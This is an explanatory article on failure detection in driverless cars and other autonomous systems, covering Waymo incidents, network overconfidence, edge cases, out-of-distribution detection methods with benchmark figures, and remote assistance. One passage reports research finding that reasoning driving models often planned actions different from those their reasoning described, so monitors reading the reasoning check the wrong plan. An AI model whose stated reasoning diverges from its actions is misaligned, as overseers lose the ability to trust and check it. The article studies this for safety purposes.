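# Failure detection in autonomous systems: recognising unfamiliar situations and calling for human help

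## Why a system must recognise the limits of its competence

Failure detection means noticing that a driverless car, robot or software agent has met a situation it cannot handle, while there is still time for it to stop safely or call a person. Engineers give this job to a monitor, a component that watches another at run time and can raise an alarm. A monitor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with both.

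On 6 November 2026, police were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway to clear debris when a driverless Waymo tried to pass them. Officers blocked it with their patrol cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Within days, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of this incident and others in which its cars entered construction zones, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The event looks like a miss, meaning that the system needed help but the monitor raised no alarm. This is an inference, since Waymo had not said whether the car sent its staff a request.

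On 20 December 2025, a blackout knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). But the cars also sometimes ask a person to confirm, and so many asked at once that answers came late and stalled cars added to the congestion. A request is a false alarm if the car would have crossed safely without help. Enough false alarms can do as much damage as a missed failure, because a car with a real problem has to wait in the same queue.

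### Confidence where there was no data

Engineers train a learned system by showing it many inputs with the right answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. These examples come from a distribution, a pattern of which inputs occur and how often. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, such as a rainy street for a car trained only on data from sunny days. Training corrects the system's outputs only on the examples, so it does not ensure that the system will respond correctly to OOD inputs.

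One might hope that the function would at least yield low confidence there. For a very common type of neural network, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the opposite. In a ReLU network each unit passes on positive values and, in the basic version, replaces negative ones with zero. The network as a whole then divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a plain linear function in each. For every class $k$ (pedestrian, cyclist, road sign) it produces a score $f_k(x)$, and its confidence in that class is

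$$\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)}}$$

As an input is scaled up by a growing factor $\alpha$, it moves in a straight line away from the data and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every score changes in proportion to $\alpha$, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. The proof needs the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in a region. With two classes and a gap of 2, the confidence is 88%. Ten times further out, the gap is about 20 and the confidence is within two parts in a billion of 100%, although the input resembles nothing in the training data.

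The theorem does not apply directly to camera images. Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, although Hein and colleagues say the same technique can in principle still produce high-confidence predictions. They also show that another type of network, which computes its scores from the distance to stored examples, falls back to equal confidence in every class far from the training data. The problem therefore comes from particular designs and training methods, not from learning itself.

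Newer networks are also better calibrated than older ones on unfamiliar images. A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent and three older kinds of image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 corrupted or harder versions of it. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy as the images became less like the originals. The older networks, already overconfident on the original images, became extremely overconfident, while the recent ones had started out underconfident and so became better calibrated.

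Engineers can rescale a network's confidence after training so that it better matches the network's accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, this cut the average gap between the two from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points for one recent network, ConvNeXt. On badly corrupted pictures, the same kind of rescaling left another recent network, EVA, worse calibrated than no rescaling at all. A correction tuned on familiar data can therefore fail in the unfamiliar conditions that a monitor is meant to detect. For driving, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) found that the learned planners of its day extrapolated overconfidently, and sometimes catastrophically, when the scene was unlike the training data.

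### Limits that a designer can write down

Vehicle engineers can also keep a system within its competence by listing the conditions in which it may operate. This list, called the operational design domain (ODD), covers the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the designers built the system. The term comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that also defines the levels of driving automation.

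Three of those levels matter for failure detection. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the person in the driver's seat watches the road throughout and catches the car's errors. At Level 3, that person may look away, so the car must detect trouble itself and issue a takeover request, at which point the person must resume driving. At Level 4, the level of a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, there may be no driver to take over. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, a Level 4 car that leaves its ODD should slow down, find a safe place and park. This puts it in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip.

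A situation can fall within a car's operational design domain (ODD) and still be out of distribution (OOD). The car can check many ODD conditions directly, with a rain sensor or a map, but the ODD lists only the conditions its writers thought of. Police slowing traffic on a dry, mapped freeway may breach none of these conditions, and the scene can still be unlike anything in the training data.

### The heavy tail

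Collecting the missing data may not be enough to solve this problem. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, used arithmetic to explain why in a 2018 talk to NASA, *Software Risk and Autonomy*. His example compares two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One world has few kinds of surprise, and the other has a great many, each extremely rare. In each world, a company drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it encounters.

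| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | with luck, none remain | 1.01 million |

The second world has a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of rare event is improbable but there are so many kinds that together they are frequent. More test driving does help there, but slowly. On the same assumptions, ten billion test miles would reveal roughly a tenth of the kinds and lengthen the interval to 1.1 million miles. Doubling the interval would take about 70 billion test miles.

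It is not clear whether real roads are like this, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual scenes. Automatic filters picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of those, leaving 0.03%, or around 300 miles in every million. This figure measures how rare unusual scenes are, but not how many different kinds there are, which determines which column of the table fits real roads.

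There is a reason to expect the number of kinds to be very large, and it comes from looking at what an edge case is. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, counts as an edge case anything that the training data under-represent, however ordinary it may seem to a person. His own team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. He distinguishes several ways in which a situation can fall outside the data:

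- A novel object or condition lies far from anything in the training set, like a flooded road for a car whose data cover only dry and wet ones.
- A gap lies between known conditions. A road that is damp after rain is neither dry nor wet, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as either.
- A new combination consists of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross. If the pole is loose and the person is holding it up, that person is a construction worker, and the car has to stay stopped until the sign turns to "slow".

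Combinations of familiar things make the tail of rare situations long, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of things combined. They are also hard to detect with a monitor that looks for strange objects, because every object in the scene is familiar. Koopman adds that retraining on a known edge case does not always fix the problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. In the position paper announced in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he had already argued that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety, so vehicles also need a way to detect unexpected situations.

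### The case for wider training instead

Some in the industry accept that rare situations will keep arising but expect vehicles to reason through them. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, agrees that nobody can collect every edge case. As Tech Brew (2026) reported, he points to the example of a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons, who has seen very little and copes with new situations by thinking them through. In January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo, a family of driving models designed to handle these rare cases by writing out a chain of reasoning before they act. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the launch that rare situations will break down into ordinary ones that the car can already handle, as ICT Business' *CES 2026* (2026) reported. If he is right, explicit detection of unfamiliar situations will matter less with every generation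 of models.

Huang and Koopman disagree most sharply about combinations of familiar parts. Breaking a scene into such parts helps only if the model also infers what they mean together. In the scene of the worker with the stop sign, the parts alone are misleading.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested the claim by running seven published driving models on scenes from a new collection of a thousand rare scenarios, including road closures, accidents and construction zones. None of the models had trained on the collection. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, planned paths that were on average 2.5 metres from the reference path, compared with 10 metres for the best model without reasoning. Reasoning seems to help, but not consistently, since AutoVLA, also a reasoning model, had the worst average of the seven,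 at 22 metres. Most models' average scores were still poor, in the range that Wagner and colleagues assign to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

They also found that in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, the action a model described in its reasoning differed from the action it then planned. The described action was usually the better one. A monitor that reads the reasoning text would therefore often be checking a plan that the car would not carry out.

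Wider training probably reduces how often a system needs help, but it has not yet removed the need for the system to recognise when it does. Research outside driving supports this. Larger models and broader pre-training improve the detection of unfamiliar images, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found significant errors even with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. In language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied training data helped monitors catch some unseen kinds of failure but not others. Nvidia's own product also reflects this need, with a conventional safety system that runs in parallel with the learned driver, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*.

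### Four requirements for useful help

Robotaxi companies send the remaining hard cases to people. Remote assistance is advice or a decision that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle at the vehicle's request, and Koopman argues that its safety depends on four things:

1. The vehicle has to detect that it needs help. Koopman calls this a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.
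2. The helper has to understand the scene. That may mean reviewing what happened before the request, for instance whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit by a car.
3. The helper needs enough time and the means to act. Getting oriented can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The helper has to be right. A car that asks about the colour of a traffic light and gets the wrong answer has no way to discover the error before it enters the junction.

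With small changes, the same requirements apply to a driver who takes back the wheel or a person who answers a robot's question. All four must hold at once, so moderate reliability at each is not enough. If each held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 81%.

A vehicle can do harm before any helper is involved, so Koopman's claim that every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four seems too strong. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) lists a safe response by the vehicle itself as a separate challenge. His example is the robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise that dragged a trapped pedestrian after a collision in 2023 because it started to move without waiting for remote help.

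A system must detect that it needs help before it can do anything else on the list, and detection involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches every unusual mile and wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary ones. If 0.03% of miles are unusual, as in Waymo's logs, a million miles would produce about 300 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous cases. Koopman warns that pressure to minimise requests therefore works against safety, and also that the more readily a cautious fleet asks for help, the larger the surge of requests its staff must be able to handle in an emergency. A better monitor would ease both problems, but one trained on examples can also encounter inputs unfamiliar to it.

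## How unfamiliar inputs are detected

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a single score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

Researchers compare detectors on two sets of inputs, one from the same source as the training data and one from elsewhere. One measure they usually report is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

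The AUROC involves no threshold, but a working monitor needs one. To calculate the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR95), researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass without an alarm, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Despite its name, this figure is a miss rate. A detector with an FPR95 of 33% misses about a third of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Some benchmarks instead report the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, but every FPR95 below is a miss rate.

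### Scores from the classifier's own outputs

Engineers call a classifier's class scores logits, and the formula given earlier that turns them into confidences the softmax. The simplest detector takes the highest confidence, the maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this confidence score, which requires only the trained classifier. It works better than the overconfidence of neural networks would suggest. When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, yet the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 90%, because its confidence on real digits was usually higher still. The score can therefore be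 used to rank inputs, even though it is a poor estimate of probability.

The ranking gets worse as unfamiliar inputs become more similar to familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a program that labels the words of newspaper text as nouns, verbs and so on. Its AUROC was 80% on Twitter posts but only 61% on blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. Its average confidence on the blogs was 93%.

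The softmax also discards information. Suppose a classifier for cars, cyclists and pedestrians gives one image the logits (12, 4, 3) and another the logits (4, −4, −5). Every logit of the second image is 8 lower. Subtracting 8 from all of them divides every exponential in the softmax formula, above and below the line, by $e^8$, and the factor cancels. Only the differences between logits matter, so the confidence is the same for both images:

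$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}+e^{-9}}\approx 0.9995$$

The energy score keeps the overall level that the softmax cancels. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it in its basic form as

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the two images have energies of about −12.0 and −4.0. Higher energy counts as less familiar, so the detector would rank the second image as the less familiar one. Liu and colleagues give a real example of such a pair from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%.

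A higher energy still does not prove that an image is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. For an image whose correct class is $y$, training minimises

$$-f_y(x)+\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

If every logit of that image rises by the same amount, the two terms change by equal and opposite amounts and the total stays the same. Training therefore does not determine the overall level of the logits, which is the information the energy score adds to the softmax. Familiar images tend to get larger logits in practice, but a dim or blurred picture of a familiar object may get small ones.

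Low energy does not prove familiarity either. In the ReLU networks described earlier, the logits of an input far from the training data change in proportion to its distance. If the highest logit rises with distance, the energy falls without limit and the input appears increasingly familiar. Unfamiliar inputs much closer to the training data can also have low energy. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that, in a classifier of users' written requests, some unfamiliar requests had energies on the familiar side of the threshold.

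### Distance from the training examples

The layers before the logits turn an image into a list of numbers called features, which can be treated as a point in space. If familiar images form clusters there, a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this in two steps. They run the labelled training images through the network and compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around these averages. They then score a new image with features $\phi(x)$ by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

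$$\min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales distance by how much the features normally vary. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this basic version flagged 55% of house-number images as unfamiliar, compared with 32% for the softmax score. Lee and colleagues raised the 55% to 96% by adding a small perturbation to each image and combining distances from several layers.

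The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested features from a trained network and rejected the bell shape for every class. They store the features of all training images instead, scale each vector to length 1, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest one:

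$$r_k(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

The method uses $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the clusters, but the training features must stay in memory while the system runs. Search software can find the neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of entries.

How well these detectors work depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image, which is easy to miss when results are averaged. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 9% on house numbers and 84% on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. For the nearest-neighbour score, the figures were 28% and 48%. The nearest-neighbour score had the better average over five test sets, at 29% compared with 38%, but a designer who chose it for that reason would have had the worse detector for images resembling house numbers.

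Both methods also rely on features trained to separate the known classes, so an unfamiliar object can land among familiar ones if it differs from them only in ways those features don't capture. Sun and colleagues obtained much tighter clusters by training the network to give images of the same class similar features, and the average FPR95 fell to 11%. It was still 39% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes.

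### Disagreement among several networks

Another approach trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how far their answers differ. Training pushes them all towards the same answers on familiar images, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. A cheaper variant, dropout sampling, runs one network several times with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. If run $m$ of $M$ gives the class probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, a common measure of disagreement is

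$$D(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. Suppose one network gives all its probability to "cyclist" and another gives all of it to "pedestrian". Their average is an even split, each network's own entropy is zero, and $D$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If each network instead splits its probability evenly between the two classes, the average is the same but $D$ is zero. $D$ therefore distinguishes disagreement between the networks from uncertainty they share, which a familiar but ambiguous sight, such as a distant figure, can also cause.

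The method takes several times as much computation for each image, and an ensemble also needs memory for several networks. The method fails when the networks give the same wrong answer, which is a real risk because they share their training data and usually their design. Far from the training data, the confidence of every ReLU network in the ensemble approaches 100%, so their outputs differ noticeably only if they happen to predict different classes.

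### Models of the data itself

A classifier learns to tell classes apart, and any ability to recognise familiar images is at best a by-product. It seems more direct to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images, and flag any image to which it assigns a low probability. *Resultant* (2024) describes the main types of generative model. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from those before it, and multiplying the predictions gives the image's probability density, or likelihood. A flow model converts the image into a code by reversible steps. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models maximise a lower bound on the likelihood.

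An autoencoder, a simpler related model, compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the detector uses the reconstruction error as its score. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector that included such reconstruction, and it beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but not all. A model that compresses well may also rebuild unfamiliar images well, especially plain ones, so the detector may miss them.

Generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the images they were trained on. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a finding by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues that many kinds of generative model give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, whichever images they trained on. If the model was trained on CIFAR-10, a detector that flags low likelihood would flag the training images before the house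 numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) found the same reversal in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024), an image generator trained only on birds gave a higher likelihood to house numbers, and to images of a single colour, than to images of birds.

One explanation is image complexity. Images that ordinary compression can shrink more have higher likelihoods, and single-colour images have the highest. House numbers have large smooth areas and few details, so even a model that has never encountered a digit can easily predict each pixel from its neighbours. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found support for this in five flow models, where simpler images gathered in the high-density regions of the latent space. The remedy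 is to subtract a second likelihood, from a general compressor or a model trained on very varied images, to cancel the advantage of simple images.

This is puzzling because the same models hardly ever generate house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) resolves the puzzle by distinguishing density from probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume. A region can have very high density and still contain almost no probability mass if it is small enough.

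In many dimensions, the point with the highest probability density can be far from almost every sample. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If each were an independent draw from a standard bell curve, the density would be highest where all of them are zero, which is a uniformly grey image. Its density would be about $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical image drawn this way. Yet practically every image drawn would lie about 55 units from the grey one, because there is vastly more space at that distance than near the centre.

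If this is the cause, a detector should flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. The typicality test does so by measuring the gap between an image's negative log-likelihood and the model's average:

$$T(x)=\left|-\log p(x)-H(p)\right|$$

The grey image would score about 1,536 and fail the test. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies this test to one image at a time and reports significant gains on house numbers and single-colour images. The test cannot detect an unfamiliar image whose likelihood happens to equal the average.

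The two explanations fit together, since simple images are the ones that fill little space. Neither suggests that a more accurate model would solve the problem, and experiments support this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared flow models of various sizes trained on faces and found no strong link between how well a model fitted the faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images. In a simple mathematical example, detection improved steadily as the model got worse. The problem therefore comes from using likelihood as the score, and a better model of the training data may not fix it.

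### Training on example outliers

A designer can also show the network some unfamiliar images during training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the training loss. For familiar images the network learns the correct class as usual, and for outliers it learns to spread its confidence evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{familiar image}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\log p_k(x')\Bigr)}_{\text{outlier}}$$

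The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers affect training. Liu and colleagues instead use a loss based on energy, which penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. This constrains the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not.

One comparison used outliers from a huge collection of web images, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 9%, and the energy version reduced it to 3%. With CIFAR-100, the average fell from 80% to 58% with outlier exposure and 48% with the energy version.

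The method depends on having suitable outliers, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already objected that there can be infinitely many kinds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under the same rules in their benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5*, and found that training on outliers helps mainly when the test images resemble them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure had the best AUROC, 88%, on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-100, because one of the test sets was close to its training outliers. On very different images it reached 81%, behind several methods trained without outliers. This kind of training therefore covers only the part of the heavy tail that a designer has thought to collect examples of, and similar cases.

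### Near and far

OpenOOD divides its unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other everyday objects, such as apples and bottles, while the far group consists of digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the image sets by difficulty, counting those on which detectors did badly as near. The table gives their AUROC figures for some of the methods above. It includes ASH, which trims and rescales a network's late features before scoring.

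| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method performs best on every test. ASH ranks first on ImageNet but last on CIFAR-10, and its performance dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with a transformer, a newer design. Energy clearly outperformed the plain softmax in the original experiments, but it does so here only on far images. The Mahalanobis score is barely better than guessing on near images from the larger collection.

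*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image to raise the softmax score, and reported a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Lee and colleagues pointed out that ODIN's designers had tuned it on samples of the unfamiliar images, which are seldom available in advance. In OpenOOD, which tuned every method on separate images, ODIN had an AUROC of 82.9% on near images for CIFAR-10, five points below the plain softmax.

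Zhang and colleagues then made the familiar images harder too, by adding pictures of known objects that were blurred, drawn in another style or newly collected. A detector should accept all of these as familiar. On ImageNet, the near AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and that of the plain softmax fell from 76% to 61%. Many detectors were responding to an image's appearance as much as to its content.

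This problem is common for vehicles. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. It calls this a covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. An alarm for every car seen at night would be correct by a strict definition of unfamiliarity, but useless if the system recognises cars well at night.

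### Detectors that use words

The newest detectors build on vision-language models such as CLIP, which trained on images paired with text and places both in one space, so that a picture of a truck lies close to the word "truck". The designer lists the names of the familiar classes, and the detector checks how well the image matches them, without any further training. If $z$ is the position of the image, $r_y$ that of the name $y$, and $\tau$ a constant that sharpens differences, a method called MCM uses the softmax over the list of familiar names $Y$:

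$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}=\max_{y\in Y}\frac{e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y'\in Y}e^{z\cdot r_{y'}/\tau}}$$

A low score means unfamiliar. NegLabel, a later method, adds thousands of unrelated names $N$ and asks how much of the total match goes to the familiar ones:

$$S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}=\frac{\sum_{y\in Y}e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y\in Y\cup N}e^{z\cdot r_y/\tau}}$$

Suppose the familiar names are "truck" and "car", and a horse-drawn carriage comes into view. Its similarity might be 0.28 to "truck" and 0.24 to "car". With $\tau=0.01$, MCM gives a score of 98%, because it compares the image only with the familiar names. If the list of unrelated names includes "carriage", with a similarity of 0.31, the NegLabel score is 5%. Other recent methods try to find better unrelated names. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, uses a model that handles both images and text to propose candidate outlier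 labels, then keeps the one least like the familiar category.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that words are an imperfect stand-in, because CLIP places texts and images in somewhat separate parts of its space. Their method starts from the words and then adjusts the reference points as unlabelled test images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 adjusts the familiar points, one with a score of at most 0.05 adjusts the outlier points, and the rest change nothing. Their results with ImageNet as the familiar data, on OpenOOD's near and far groups, are among the best published so far:

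| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 85.8% | 97.7% | 52.9% | 13.2% |

The best near AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5 was 82.2%, from ASH with a network trained on artificially varied images. The best score has risen by less than four points in three years, and the best detector in this table still misses more than half of the near images when set to flag one familiar image in twenty.

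Even this result may overstate how well the method would work in practice. The method learns about outliers from the test images, and one of the two near sets alone contains 49,000 unfamiliar images, compared with 45,000 familiar ones. A vehicle that rarely meets anything unfamiliar would give it few examples to learn from, and the false alarms among them would move the outlier points toward familiar images.

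Word-based detection also changes what "unfamiliar" means. The detector checks only whether an input is on the designer's list, and CLIP's training images are so varied that it may know an input well even if the list leaves it out. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that evaluations commonly fix which data count as familiar before the test begins. Nobody has done this for the situations that arise on a road. Koopman's construction worker holding up a loose stop sign would match "person" and "stop sign" very well, so a detector of this kind would probably not flag the scene.

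### What a score means on the road

Benchmarks contain far more unfamiliar inputs than real driving does. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in their original paper that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other.

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes while flagging 5% of normal ones. Out of 10,000 scenes, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,999, or about 500, false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

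$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+499.95}\approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 500. If the car judged a new scene every ten seconds, it would raise a false alarm roughly every three minutes.

This detector performs well by benchmark standards. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 99%. At the same false-alarm rate, Hu and colleagues' detector catches only 47% of near images. If it performed the same way on the road, about 1 alarm in 1,060 would be correct, and it would miss more than half of the unfamiliar scenes.

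To catch 95% of unfamiliar scenes and have half of its alarms be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 normal scenes, roughly 500 times fewer than an FPR95 of 5% allows. Benchmarks seldom report performance at such a strict threshold, and it can't be inferred from the AUROC or FPR95. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at that threshold, depending on how many normal scenes get extreme scores.

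A vehicle can reduce false alarms somewhat by waiting for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive camera frames were independent, requiring two alarms would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. But frames a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same picture, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause another in the next. Each extra frame also delays the response to a real danger.

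## Why an unfamiliar input and a wrong output are different things

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares an input with the training data, but people get hurt when the system's output is wrong. The two often coincide, though not always. A car trained only on summer driving could meet all four combinations:

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | On a dry road by day, it recognises the car ahead | On the same road, it overlooks a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van |
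| Unfamiliar input | In its first snowfall, it still recognises the car ahead | It meets an overturned trailer and treats it as open road |

A perfect OOD detector would raise an alarm in both cases in the bottom row, where the input is unfamiliar, but alarms are needed for safety in both cases in the right-hand column, where the output is wrong. The detector would therefore miss the overlooked pedestrian and raise a false alarm in the snow.

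Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader to show where errors come from. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because its engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues call all three cases out of distribution, but a detector that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to flag a sign that appears in that data.

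A failure predictor targets the right-hand column directly. It estimates whether the system's output is wrong, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is right:

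$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

A good monitor flags the inputs that a model gets wrong. Those inputs depend on the model, so a new network trained on the same data may need alarms for different inputs.

One objection to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. In one experiment, brightening CIFAR-10 pictures in steps lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any of these steps could count as the point where the pictures become unfamiliar, whereas the network's answer for a given picture is either right or wrong.

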